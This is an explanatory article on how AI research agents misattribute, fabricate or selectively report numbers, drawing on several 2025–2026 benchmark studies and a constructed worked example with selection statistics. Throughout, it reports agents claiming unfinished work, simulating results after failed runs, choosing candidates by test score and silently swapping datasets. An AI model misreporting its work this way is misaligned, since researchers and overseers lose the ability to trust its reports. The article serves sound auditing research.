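# Real numbers misattributed to the wrong run, configuration or data split in AI-written research

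## What a reported number claims and how it can be attached to the wrong result

A research agent is a system built on a large language model that runs experiments and writes up the results with little or no human help. A person gives it a question, a computer and a budget, and the agent writes and runs the programs, reads the output and produces a paper. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 2026 experiment in which humans picked the broad themes, agents picked the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and 936 studies appeared within twelve weeks.

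A number in an AI-written paper is misattributed if the agent measured it, but on different data, with different settings or with an older version of its program than the paper describes. A fabricated number is one that no experiment produced. The difference matters to auditors because a search of the agent's files will find the misattributed number and so seem to confirm it. When researchers hand-checked papers from one group of agents, most of the unsupported numbers they found were misattributed.

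### What an agent leaves behind

The paper is the smallest part of an agent's output. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-up papers to fifteen scientific articles. They defined a submission as the paper, its code and its execution logs, and told the agents beforehand that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of the agents' folders as the paper's source text and PDF, code, configuration files, logs, every result file the agent wrote and, for some agents, a transcript of the whole session. Sixteen of the 135 folders were too big for the 10 gigabytes of storage available.

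A log is the text that a program prints while it runs, often a line for each training step with the time and the current error. A result file stores measurements for other programs to read, usually as names paired with values. For example, a block labelled "seed 3" might pair the name "test accuracy" with the value 0.843. An evidence entry is a single value from a log or result file, together with the name, column, line or file path that identifies it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept only machine-written result files and logs as evidence, because a number in the agent's own notes or code does not prove that an experiment produced it. The identifying words are often all that ties a value to its origin. If the agent names the entry "acc" and the file "results_new", those names don't show which run, configuration or data split the value came from.

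Every measurement comes from a run, which is one execution of an experiment with a fixed code version, configuration, seed and set of data. The configuration is the list of settings, such as model size, number of training steps and learning rate (how far each step moves the model). The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Runs that differ only in seed give somewhat different scores, so researchers report the average over several seeds. The data split is the division of the data into a training part, a validation part for choosing between settings and a test part for the final measurement. The code version is the state of the program at the time of the run. Agents rewrite their programs many times during a project, and results from old versions stay in the folder unless somebody deletes them.

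R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a trial in which agents had six days to work on a research question and ran hundreds of experiments with no human in the loop. Suppose a project consists of 300 runs, and each saves its accuracy on the validation and test sets after each of 20 passes through the training data. The project folder then holds 12,000 accuracies, many of them nearly equal, and the paper will print a few dozen.

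### One value and six conditions

An agent that reports "mean test accuracy 81.5%" for its method claims both a value and at least six conditions under which it obtained that value: the model, the metric, the aggregation over seeds, the configuration, the split and the code version. Changing any one of these conditions gives a different quantity, which may have a different value.

The most obvious condition attached to a reported number is the model that produced it, and agents get even that wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that reported a fidelity (a measure of how close a computed quantum state comes to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, when the files had that value for the baseline used for comparison. In a claim about mean accuracy, the metric is accuracy, the share of examples the model classifies correctly, and not another score computed from the same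 predictions. "Mean" indicates that the number is an average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found a paper that presented the result of one seed as the average over three.

A language model's test score can depend heavily on the configuration. The research organisation Epoch AI found that a single model's results varied between 74 and 80 percent depending on the test setup, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On a coding test, switching the software that controls the model and gives it tools changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points. A score reported without its settings is therefore only a rough measure of the model.

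The split matters because an agent works towards the scores it can see. A benchmark for automated research from the company Bespoke Labs shows the agent its validation scores and hides its test scores. As the agent keeps trying, its best validation score so far cannot fall, but the test score of the submission that earned it sometimes does, because the agent has begun to overfit the validation examples.

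Readers are least able to check the code version from the text. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans an addition to an existing model but, while programming, turns it into a replacement for that model. The score is real, but it comes from a different comparison than the one the agent planned. The paper uses "claim drift" to mean an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its attributed sources, code or experiments. The term covers more than numbers, and it excludes design changes that the agent documents and carries through to the method description and conclusion.

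The phrase "mean test accuracy 81.5%" gives three of the six conditions. Readers have to find the other three (the model, the configuration and the code version) in the methods section, an appendix or the released code. The agent may therefore copy the wrong value into a correct description, or copy the right value and describe the experiment wrongly. The failures recorded for *Into the Unknown* include a paper that claims 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, and another that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine. The results table in such a paper can match the files exactly even though the text describes a different experiment.

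### A constructed example

In this invented example, an agent has developed a classifier and compares it with an existing one. The agent writes in its paper, "Over five seeds our method reaches a mean test accuracy of X%, against 81.9% for the baseline." Its files contain the accuracies below, including the means. Each letter stands for a batch of runs that share code and configuration and differ only in the seed.

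| Batch | Settings and code | Split | Accuracy by seed (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | settings stated in the paper, current code | test, 1,000 examples | 81.2, 80.4, 84.3, 79.9, 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Run A | settings stated in the paper, current code | validation, 500 examples | 82.8, 82.2, 84.6, 81.8, 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Run B | another learning rate, current code | test | 82.9, 82.1, 83.5, 82.0, 82.5 | 82.6 |
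| Run C | code before a bug fix | test | no record | 83.7 |

The correct X is 81.5, which puts the new method 0.4 points below the baseline. The five scores behind X range from 79.9 to 84.3, so a careful author would claim no real difference in either direction. But the files contain four other numbers that could be reported as X, and each would put the new method above the baseline.

The value 84.3 is the test accuracy of Run A's third seed. The model, metric, configuration, split and code version all match the paper's description. Only the aggregation is wrong, and with this value the method leads by 2.4 points.

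The 83.0 figure is the mean of the right five runs, but it is Run A's validation accuracy instead of its test accuracy. It gives a lead of 1.1 points. When an agent has picked settings because they did well on the validation examples, validation accuracy should be somewhat higher than test accuracy, so reporting it as test accuracy tends to make the method look better than it is.

Run B's 82.6 is a true mean over five seeds, on the test data, with the current code, but the run used a learning rate that the paper does not mention. Its lead of 0.7 points is the smallest of the four and would stand out least in a comparison with the real result.

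The last candidate, 83.7, comes from Run C and puts the method 1.8 points ahead. The agent has since fixed a bug in the program that produced it. A bug can lower a score or raise it, for instance by letting test examples into the training data, so either way 83.7 is not valid evidence about the current method. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that a record of an agent's successive calls does not by itself show that a later draft has reused an invalidated result.

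Run C's second defect is that only the mean survives, so nobody can tell whether it comes from five seeds, three or one. Wang and colleagues sort claims into supported, drifted and unverifiable. In their scheme, a missing record makes a claim unverifiable without showing that it is false, but a mismatch confirmed by an auditor takes precedence. Run C's old code is a confirmed mismatch, so it determines the classification even though the seed records are also missing. Gaps in the records are common. In the grading of *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate versions of the files or records that the task required, which included training logs for each seed.

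The five versions of the sentence differ only in X, and all five figures are plausible, so a reviewer who has only the paper cannot pick out the true one. In the study of the 936 agent-written papers, evaluation based on the manuscript text alone similarly missed errors in the experimental code, Times Higher Education reports. Searching the files for the number is not enough either, because 84.3, 83.0, 82.6 and 83.7 all appear in them.

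All four errors favour the new method, but the example does not support inferring a motive from this. The table holds 19 accuracies for the method, counting the means, and 18 of them are wrong for this sentence. Thirteen of those 18 are above 81.9. An agent that picked one of the wrong values at random would therefore report a win about seven times in ten, because validation scores and the scores of discarded variants happen to be higher than the correct result. A bias towards favourable errors across many papers would still merit an auditor's attention, but only if it exceeded what random copying from those papers' files would produce.

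### Correct, misattributed, fabricated, selected

The same example shows the differences between cases that discussions of unreliable AI papers often conflate. If the agent writes 81.5, the number is correct, because an entry in the files has this value and all six conditions hold for that entry. "Correct" means only that the description fits the record; the experiment may still be badly designed. If the agent writes 84.3 as the mean over five seeds, the number is misattributed. If it writes 86.4, which no run produced, the number is fabricated.

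In the fourth case, the agent labels a number correctly but chooses it because it is favourable, as in "The best of our five seeds reaches a test accuracy of 84.3%." Checking the number against its source would reveal no error, but a reader who sees no other figure will think better of the method than the evidence warrants.

However, the difference between selection and misattribution is small and can depend on what the rest of the paper reports. Suppose "The best of our five seeds" is replaced with "Our method", so that the sentence reads "Our method reaches a test accuracy of 84.3%." The sentence doesn't mention a mean, but readers will assume the figure is one if the paper otherwise reports means over five seeds, and it seems right to count it as misattributed. It is a selected result if the paper reports single seeds throughout.

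Run B shows a less visible way to mix up data splits. The agent could correct its sentence by changing the learning rate in the methods section to Run B's, and 82.6 would then be labeled correctly. Whether the result is also fair depends on how the agent chose that learning rate. Choosing it on the validation data is normal practice. If the agent chose it because the test scores were higher, it used the test data as validation data, and "test accuracy" no longer means what readers assume, a final measurement on data that played no part in the choice. Lee and colleagues list this use of held-out data during development as an integrity failure, separate from reporting numbers that contradict the evidence. The files may contain no trace of this failure, because it lies in the agent's reason for choosing the learning rate.

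A fabricated number can also look like a misattributed one. Suppose the agent never looked at its files and made up 83.0 because it sounded right. An auditor who searches the folder finds that value as Run A's validation mean and concludes that the agent confused two splits. The files would be the same in either case. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous case, in which a paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the matching entry in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds for one step. They label this "wrong source", meaning that the value occurs only in connection with something else. The label doesn't show whether the agent copied the time or invented a factor that happened to match it.

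Even an invented value can have a result file behind it. An agent can write a number directly into its program and have the program save it, which produces a file that looks like the record of a measurement. Lee and colleagues checked for hard-coded results of this sort and found them in two of the 135 submissions. To catch them, an auditor has to read the code as well as the output.

The opposite mistake is to treat every number missing from the files as invented. In the example, the 0.4-point gap between method and baseline is correct, but it need not appear in any file because the agent would have calculated it while writing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label numbers without a supporting entry "not found" rather than "fabricated". Some of these numbers were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like quantities the agent had derived while writing and never saved.

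## Hand-checked numbers in papers written by AI agents

Someone has to read the paper alongside the files to find misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this for 256 numbers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. The benchmark suits this check because Lee and colleagues published the nine agents' complete working folders and an automated judge's verdicts on every submission.

### The benchmark and its integrity rubric

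The fifteen problems come from ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories. They proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and chose only problems that an agent can work on entirely in code. In one, the agent must determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm tolerates before its output fails. In another, it must find a strategy that reconstructs functions from fewer measurements than two existing strategies need.

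Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and either a server with eight H200 graphics processors or a machine with 32 virtual processors, and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its submission. Four agents ran on Claude models from Anthropic, two on GPT models from OpenAI, and three on open-weight models, which anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3).

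Each problem has two rubrics, which are lists of questions for grading a submission. One covers the scientific goals, and the other, the integrity rubric, covers conduct that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever its results. Claude Opus 5 drafted both, and the scientists then corrected them. Some integrity questions are about record-keeping, such as whether the agent working on a plasma wave problem recorded its chosen model in a plan file before the runs began. On another problem, the scientist relaxed a ban on changing the network's design, so that only undisclosed, untested or unfairly resourced changes count as violations. The task instructions stated all of these conditions in advance.

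An LLM judge inspected each submission in full and answered the rubric's questions four times. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also powered one of the nine agents. A submission passes a question if at least three of the four gradings pass it, and fails the integrity rubric if it fails any question. With about 18 questions per submission, an agent with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one would pass all 18 only 40 percent of the time.

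Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on eleven of its fifteen problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed, even when Lee and colleagues required only 90 percent of the questions.

The researchers sorted the violations into seven overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 it reported numbers that contradict the recorded evidence, and in 68 it claimed work that the agent had not completed. Another 23 submissions used held-out data during development, 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, 15 misreported the results of a baseline, and two presented hard-coded values as computed. The first two counts total 175, so at least 61 of the 114 failing submissions had both problems. The count of 85 does not separate misattributed numbers from invented ones.

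### Failures by type of question

Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the judge's answers to individual questions. The four gradings combined contained 2,376 answers, of which 469 were failures. The researchers grouped the questions into families and calculated each family's failure rate.

| What the questions are about | Share failed |
|---|---|
| Match between paper and code | 52% |
| Whether numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
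| Disclosure of what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Keeping to the method stated beforehand | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent executed | 26% |
| Honest treatment of baselines | 8% |
| Selective reporting | 5% |
| Hard-coded values | 1% |
| Use of external code | 1% |
| Repeating the published method instead of new work | 0% |

The failures are concentrated in the questions that compare the paper with the work behind it. One paper described an "identical schedule" for all conditions, but the records show different schedules. Another described a model term that the final simulation never applies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents' failures are mostly misdescriptions of work they did, and seldom outright cheating.

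The table supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. A false claim about what the agent ran can be as harmless as rounding nine seeds up to ten, but it can also describe an experiment that never took place. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in half of all submissions. The low rates further down the table may also partly reflect what a judge can see, since hard-coded values and selective reporting don't necessarily contradict the result files.

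Run length does not appear to explain the mismatches, even if long projects leave messier records. Submissions that failed the integrity rubric took a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed, but the slower agents were also the weaker ones. After Alfaqeeh and colleagues adjusted for the agent and the problem, run length no longer had a measurable effect. Lee and colleagues also found no association when they compared different runs by the same agent.

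The agents' habits in checking their own work seem to explain this better. Lee and colleagues studied the session records of 64 submissions, and in 58 of them the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two values of a parameter but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. On another problem, Claude Opus 4.8 ended by counting formatting errors and placeholders, matched a few values to its own summary file and declared the paper verified. This check would not have caught a value that the summary listed under the wrong run.

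The judge's verdicts cannot show how many of the untraceable numbers are misattributed. They also cover few numbers. The rubric has an average of 2.4 questions per submission on whether numbers are traceable, whereas the 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process each contain about 147 numbers that look like measurements. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with the scientists' on research goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, but not on the accuracy of particular numbers.

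### Labelling 256 numbers

For the hand check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues considered only numbers that had at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. They left out whole numbers because most are counts, years or indices. Their sample therefore excludes misstated numbers of seeds or training passes, although the judge caught some of these.

The labelling had two rounds. In the first, the researchers drew ten submissions, one of which contained no usable numbers, and took up to 22 numbers from each. They used the first ten numbers for practice, which left 184. For the second round, they drew one new submission per agent and nine numbers from each. They dropped GPT-6 Astra's submission before looking at its numbers, because their software had not finished processing it. The second round therefore had 72 numbers from eight submissions, and none from GPT-6 Astra,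 the agent with the best integrity record.

The researchers' own rule-based checker had certified about 40 percent of the numbers, meaning that it had traced them to a fitting result. The annotators did not see the checker's verdicts. They saw each number highlighted in its sentence or table cell, along with the three evidence entries that matched it best, and could open other files before choosing one of four labels.

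| Label | Meaning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | a result entry gives this value for the quantity described | 112 | 46 | 158 |
| Wrong source | the value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Not found | no entry supports the value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Not a claim | a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 33 | 12 | 45 |

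Without the 45 settings and extraction errors, 211 numerical claims remain. The annotators could trace 158 of them. Of the 53 they could not trace, 47 (89 percent) had a wrong source and six were not found.

These raw shares do not describe the papers themselves, because the sample contains too many certified claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues correct for this by giving each labelled claim a weight:

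weight = number of eligible claims in its group ÷ number of labelled claims in its group

Each submission's claims form two groups, certified and uncertified. Suppose a paper has 100 eligible numbers, of which the checker certified 10, and the annotators label 8 of the certified numbers and 12 of the 90 uncertified ones. Each labelled certified number then stands for 10/8 = 1.25 numbers in the paper, and each labelled uncertified number stands for 90/12 = 7.5.

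Weighting lowers the wrong-source share of the unsupported claims from 89 to 81 percent, which means that the average "not found" claim weighs about 1.8 times as much as the average "wrong source" claim. This is probably because the checker cannot certify a number whose value is missing from the files, so such numbers are always in the uncertified group, where each labelled claim stands for many others. By contrast, the checker wrongly certified seven of the 53 unsupported claims, and these have small weights.

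The weighted share is the better estimate for the sampled papers, but it is based on very few observations. The six "not found" claims account for 19 percent of the weight, about three percentage points each. Even without weights, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for 47 out of 53 runs from 77 to 96 percent, and it would be wider if it allowed for similarities between claims from the same paper. Weighting also lowers the overall share of claims that the annotators could trace in the second round, from 77 percent in the sample to an estimated 70 percent or so in the papers.

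### Where the misplaced values came from

In some of the 47 cases, the agent reported the right kind of quantity but took the number from the wrong model. One paper gives an error of 0.144 for a control model that works on raw input, at one setting of an equation's coefficients. The files contain a mean relative error of 0.1437, but it belongs to a variant with a learned encoder, which first converts the input into a more compact form. Similarly, one paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method.

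Other papers confused different summaries of the same kind of experiment. One reported a relative L2 error (the size of the difference between the predicted and true solutions, divided by the size of the true solution) of 0.045 for its proposed encoder. The files do contain 0.0453, but under the name "rel_l2_std", which marks it as a standard deviation, a measure of how much the error varies between repetitions. A large error can vary very little between repetitions, so this number doesn't show how accurate the encoder was. It also comes from a run with a different configuration, part of an ablation, in which the researcher removes or changes a component to see what it contributes.

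This group also includes cases where one seed's result is reported as the mean over three. These are probably the hardest for a reader to suspect, because a single seed's score is usually close to the mean. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found another case in this group, an absolute error reported as a relative one.

The agent is less likely to have copied a number when the matching entry has nothing to do with the claim. The overhead factor of 1.57 that matched a timing line is one example. Another paper reports 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the entry that fits best is a training setting. An agent looking for a result has little reason to copy it from a list of settings, so the match is probably a coincidence and the number's real origin is unknown. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such unrelated matches as "a few cases" but do not count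 the patterns separately.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Chance matches are a bigger problem for the 81 percent figure than these few cases suggest. To find out how often a wrong number appears in the files by chance, Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered each of 1,351 numbers by adding 7 to its last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 87 percent of the altered numbers still matched some entry in the agent's files, and 72 percent did when the researchers ignored bulk data such as long lists of raw values.

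If an agent made up plausible numbers, most of them would therefore match an entry in its own files by chance. The annotators would have labelled many of these "wrong source", so a wrong-source share of around 80 percent could arise without any copying. Outside the bulk data, 48 of the 53 unsupported numbers (91 percent) match an entry, compared with 72 percent of decoys, which is some evidence of copying. But numbers with fewer digits match more easily, and the two sets may differ in digit count. The named examples are better evidence of copying than the overall share, because in them the metric is right and only the run or model is wrong.

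Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that the typical agent did the work, recorded the results and then attached some of them to the wrong experiment. They see fabrication as a matter of intent that calls for detection and sanctions, and misattribution as a record-keeping problem that calls for better tools. The labels justify a narrower conclusion. A search of the files would find most of the unsupported numbers in these papers, so such a search is inadequate as an audit. The labels don't show that the errors were innocent, and the researchers do not report whether the 47 errors tended to favour the agents' own methods.

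The labels are fairly reproducible. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the claims from the second round and agreed with the first on 45. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. This measure adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each label, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

That figure includes four corrections. An AI assistant helped compare the first annotator's labels with the written rules, and the annotator then changed four labels that broke the rules. One of them, for example, had not counted a grid spacing as a setting. Before the changes, the two annotators agreed on 41 of the 48 claims (kappa 0.75). The second annotator had already chosen the corrected label in all four cases, so the changes were probably right, but 0.75 is the fairer estimate of how well two people agree when nobody reviews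 their labels afterwards.

The first annotator was less consistent with earlier decisions. When relabelling 20 claims from the first round without seeing the original labels, this annotator chose the same label for 15, a kappa of 0.56. All five changes were towards "wrong source". This suggests that the first round, which supplied 35 of the 47 wrong-source claims, if anything missed some misattributed numbers, though 20 claims are too few to estimate how many. The labelling rules were also still developing during that round, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

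Both annotators co-authored the study. They did not see the checker's verdicts or each other's labels, but they knew what the study was about. An outside panel would reduce any bias from this. An annotator who overlooks the correct entry among thousands will also label a traceable number "wrong source", and more time per claim would reduce these errors.

All the labels also come from a single benchmark with unusual conditions. The instruction that every number must trace to a log entry may have discouraged the agents from inventing results. The tasks were computational, and the agents saved their results mostly as text files that a program can read. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not claim that agents in general misreport numbers more often than they fabricate them.

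### Fabricated results in MLR-Bench

An earlier study seems to point the other way. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produce "fabricated or invalidated experimental results" in 80 percent of cases, which means eight of the ten tasks that the researchers selected by hand for testing experiments. With so few tasks, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. The full benchmark has 201 open-ended research tasks taken from workshops at three large machine learning conferences.

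The agent in these tests was Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the eight tasks, it based its results on synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment it was supposed to run. LLM judges with access to the code identified these cases, and Chen and colleagues then read the agent's execution records to find the cause. Typically, a program had crashed or a software package was missing, and the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabricating results.

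The category includes more than invented numbers. If an agent cannot load a dataset and instead trains a real model on artificial data it made up, the resulting accuracy is a real measurement, but a paper that reports it as accuracy on the original dataset misattributes it. If the agent's program just prints plausible-looking scores, the scores are fabricated. The figure of eight out of ten does not separate these two cases.

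In an appendix, Chen and colleagues use a narrower category, "faked experimental results", for data or outcomes that an agent fabricated or experiments that it never performed. They applied it to their own agent and to AI Scientist-v2, another system that writes complete papers. Two language models searched the papers for such cases, and human annotators checked the evidence. The annotators confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten tasks for each system, and in almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers. Because they checked only what the models flagged, they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find cases that both models missed.

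Some of the human reviewers' suspicions in the same study were based only on implausible values. One reviewer thought a reported score of 0.65 for random sampling looked fabricated because it should have been close to 0.5. The number may have been fabricated, but it could equally have been another method's score from the same experiment, and only checking the result files could have shown which.

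The two studies count different things, so their findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues count tasks in which the results did not come from a real experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count numbers that do not match their own description, and their labels can hardly detect the failure that is most common in MLR-Bench. If an agent's program saves a simulated accuracy of 0.91 under the proposed method's name and the paper reports it for that method, an annotator will label the number "traceable". Every number in a paper could get this label even if the agent ran no real experiments.

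The judge's verdicts in *Into the Unknown* allow only a very rough comparison of how common fabrication is. Hard-coded results are the closest equivalent to simulated scores, while false claims of completed work overlap with MLR-Bench's definition of faked results. The newer agents produced something like fabrication in 1 percent or 50 percent of their submissions, depending on which category is used, compared with 80 percent for the older agent.

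Different circumstances probably explain part of the difference. The fabrication in MLR-Bench tended to follow a failed run, on a server with four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards from 2020. The agents in *Into the Unknown* ran on models more than a year newer, often had far better hardware, and could keep repairing their programs without a time limit. An agent that gets its experiment to run has less need to simulate the result, but it also produces many more real values that it can mix up. This would explain a shift from fabricated to misattributed numbers as agents improve, but it is untested because neither study ran old and new agents on the same tasks.

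## Best runs and validation scores reported as test results

If an agent repeats an experiment and reports its best score as the typical one, simple statistics predict the size of the error. Suppose that scores from different seeds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Then

expected best score = mean + c × standard deviation

where c depends only on the number of runs. It is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. One run has only a 3.4 percent chance of landing more than 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, but with 20 runs the chance that at least one does is about even.

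In the constructed example, Run A's five test accuracies have a mean of 81.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the baseline has 81.9 percent. An agent that reported only the best of several such runs could expect these results:

| Runs to pick from | Expected best accuracy (%) | Apparent lead over the baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 2.2 |
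| 20 | 84.7 | 2.8 |

The agent doesn't need unusual luck for this. If Run A's mean and standard deviation are the true ones, a single run has about a 41 percent chance of scoring above 81.9 percent, and there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of five runs will.

If a reported number is the best of five runs, an auditor needs the scores of the other four to correct it. Subtracting two points would not correct it, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For Run A, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation is 1.0 to 4.9 points.

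Giving the baseline the same number of runs helps but does not always make the comparison fair. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Implementation Lottery* that the more variable of two equally good candidates has the higher expected maximum. If a new method has a standard deviation of 1.7 points and an equally good baseline has one of 0.5, comparing the best of ten runs of each will put the new method about 1.8 points ahead on average.

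The error also grows if the agent picks a different best run for every dataset. Suppose it tests a method on ten datasets, with ten runs on each and Run A's spread on every dataset. Picking the best run on each dataset raises every score, and so the average, by an expected 2.6 points. Picking the one seed with the best average over all ten datasets would raise the average by only about 0.8 points, because a seed that is lucky on one dataset is often unlucky on another. Reporting a separate best run for each dataset also makes the table more persuasive, since the method seems to improve on the baseline on almost every dataset.

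### Why a winning validation score is too high

A validation score can be too high even if the agent runs each setting only once. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent will rarely classify exactly 400 of 500 validation examples correctly. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the true accuracy, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

If an agent compares 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and each validation score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, too high. The winning setting's test score does not have this error as long as the test examples played no part in the choice. But if the agent reports the validation score as test accuracy, the paper overstates the result by about 3.3 points on average.

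This calculation assumes that the settings make their errors independently, but in practice they are all scored on the same 500 examples, and an easy batch raises all their scores without favoring any of them. The expected excess depends on how often one setting is right where another is wrong. Two independent settings with 80 percent accuracy would disagree in this way on 32 percent of the examples. If the actual settings disagree on only 8 percent, the expected excess halves to 1.7 points. It also shrinks if the settings differ in quality, and it almost disappears when one is so much better that it would score highest on any sample.

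More attempts increase the excess, but slowly. With 100 equally good and independent settings, c is 2.51 and the excess is 4.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for 20 settings. In the Bespoke Labs benchmark, an agent can submit as often as it likes for 24 hours and receives a validation score each time. These figures are only a rough guide to such a benchmark, because an agent that keeps improving its best setting so far does not draw independent settings.

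An auditor also can't identify a validation score just because it is high. In the constructed example, Run A's validation mean is 1.5 points above its test mean. Chance differences between 500 validation examples and 1,000 test examples have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 1.5-point gap could easily arise by chance without any selection. All five seeds score higher on validation, but this adds little evidence because they all use the same examples.

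### Choosing the run with the better test score

An agent can also compare its candidates on the test set and continue with the one that scores best. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do this. Both systems take a project from plan to paper, and The AI Scientist v2 also appeared in MLR-Bench.

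The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. For example, a rule might require an even number of squares and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a classifier using 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

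Each system carried out complete research projects and logged every attempt. From each project, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They presented these to the part of the system that decides which candidate to pursue or report. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and presented the five again. They did this ten times for each of 20 projects, giving 200 choices per system with the original scores and 200 with the reversed scores.

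| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

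A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both conditions, apart from chance, but neither system did. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best test score and the worst validation score in almost half of the trials. It chose one of the three candidates ranked in between in about one trial in five.

Luo and colleagues conclude that The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both systematically favour strong test results even when training or validation results are weak. That conclusion fits The AI Scientist v2 better than Agent Laboratory, which picked the candidate with the best test score in 10 percent of the reversed trials, half the rate expected from random picking. The test scores clearly influenced Agent Laboratory, but it still relied mostly on training and validation results.

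The reversal may also have made some records look suspicious. With this many examples, one model's validation and test accuracy should rarely differ by more than two points. If the five candidates' scores were far apart, a high validation score beside a low test score would look like a programming error, and a careful human might avoid that candidate too. This could explain some of the shift away from the top candidate. It explains the choice of the bottom candidate less well, because that candidate's two scores differ just as much.

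Both systems ran on language models that are now old. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with OpenAI's o3-mini because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original choice, was no longer available. But the weakness is partly in the surrounding software, which gives test scores to the component that makes the selection and would do the same with a newer model.

Choosing the candidate with the best test score inflates the reported result, and the inflation is larger when the test set is small. With five equally good candidates at 80 percent accuracy, it adds about half a point if there are 10,000 independent test examples, but 3.7 points if there are 160. If the paper correctly labels the number as the chosen candidate's test accuracy, an auditor can discover the selection only by finding the rejected candidates in the logs.

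### Scores from substituted data

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues caught the systems reporting results from the wrong data. They secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in some runs also in the training set. Even a classifier that has learned the hidden rule will be marked wrong on the reversed labels, so its test accuracy should be about 80 or 70 percent, and a much higher score means something is wrong with the evaluation.

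The researchers expected such scores to reveal systems that trained on the test data, but they found no case of this. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97.5 percent in another. In these four runs and one more, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and its logs give faster training or prototyping as the reason for one synthetic dataset. Neither of its two papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either.

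If the systems really trained and tested classifiers on the substitutes, these scores are misattributed rather than fabricated, as with the artificial data in MLR-Bench. The ceiling of 70 or 80 percent reveals a substitution only when the score exceeds it. Agent Laboratory reported 66 percent on synthetic data, below the ceiling of 70, and the researchers had to look at its records to find the substitution.

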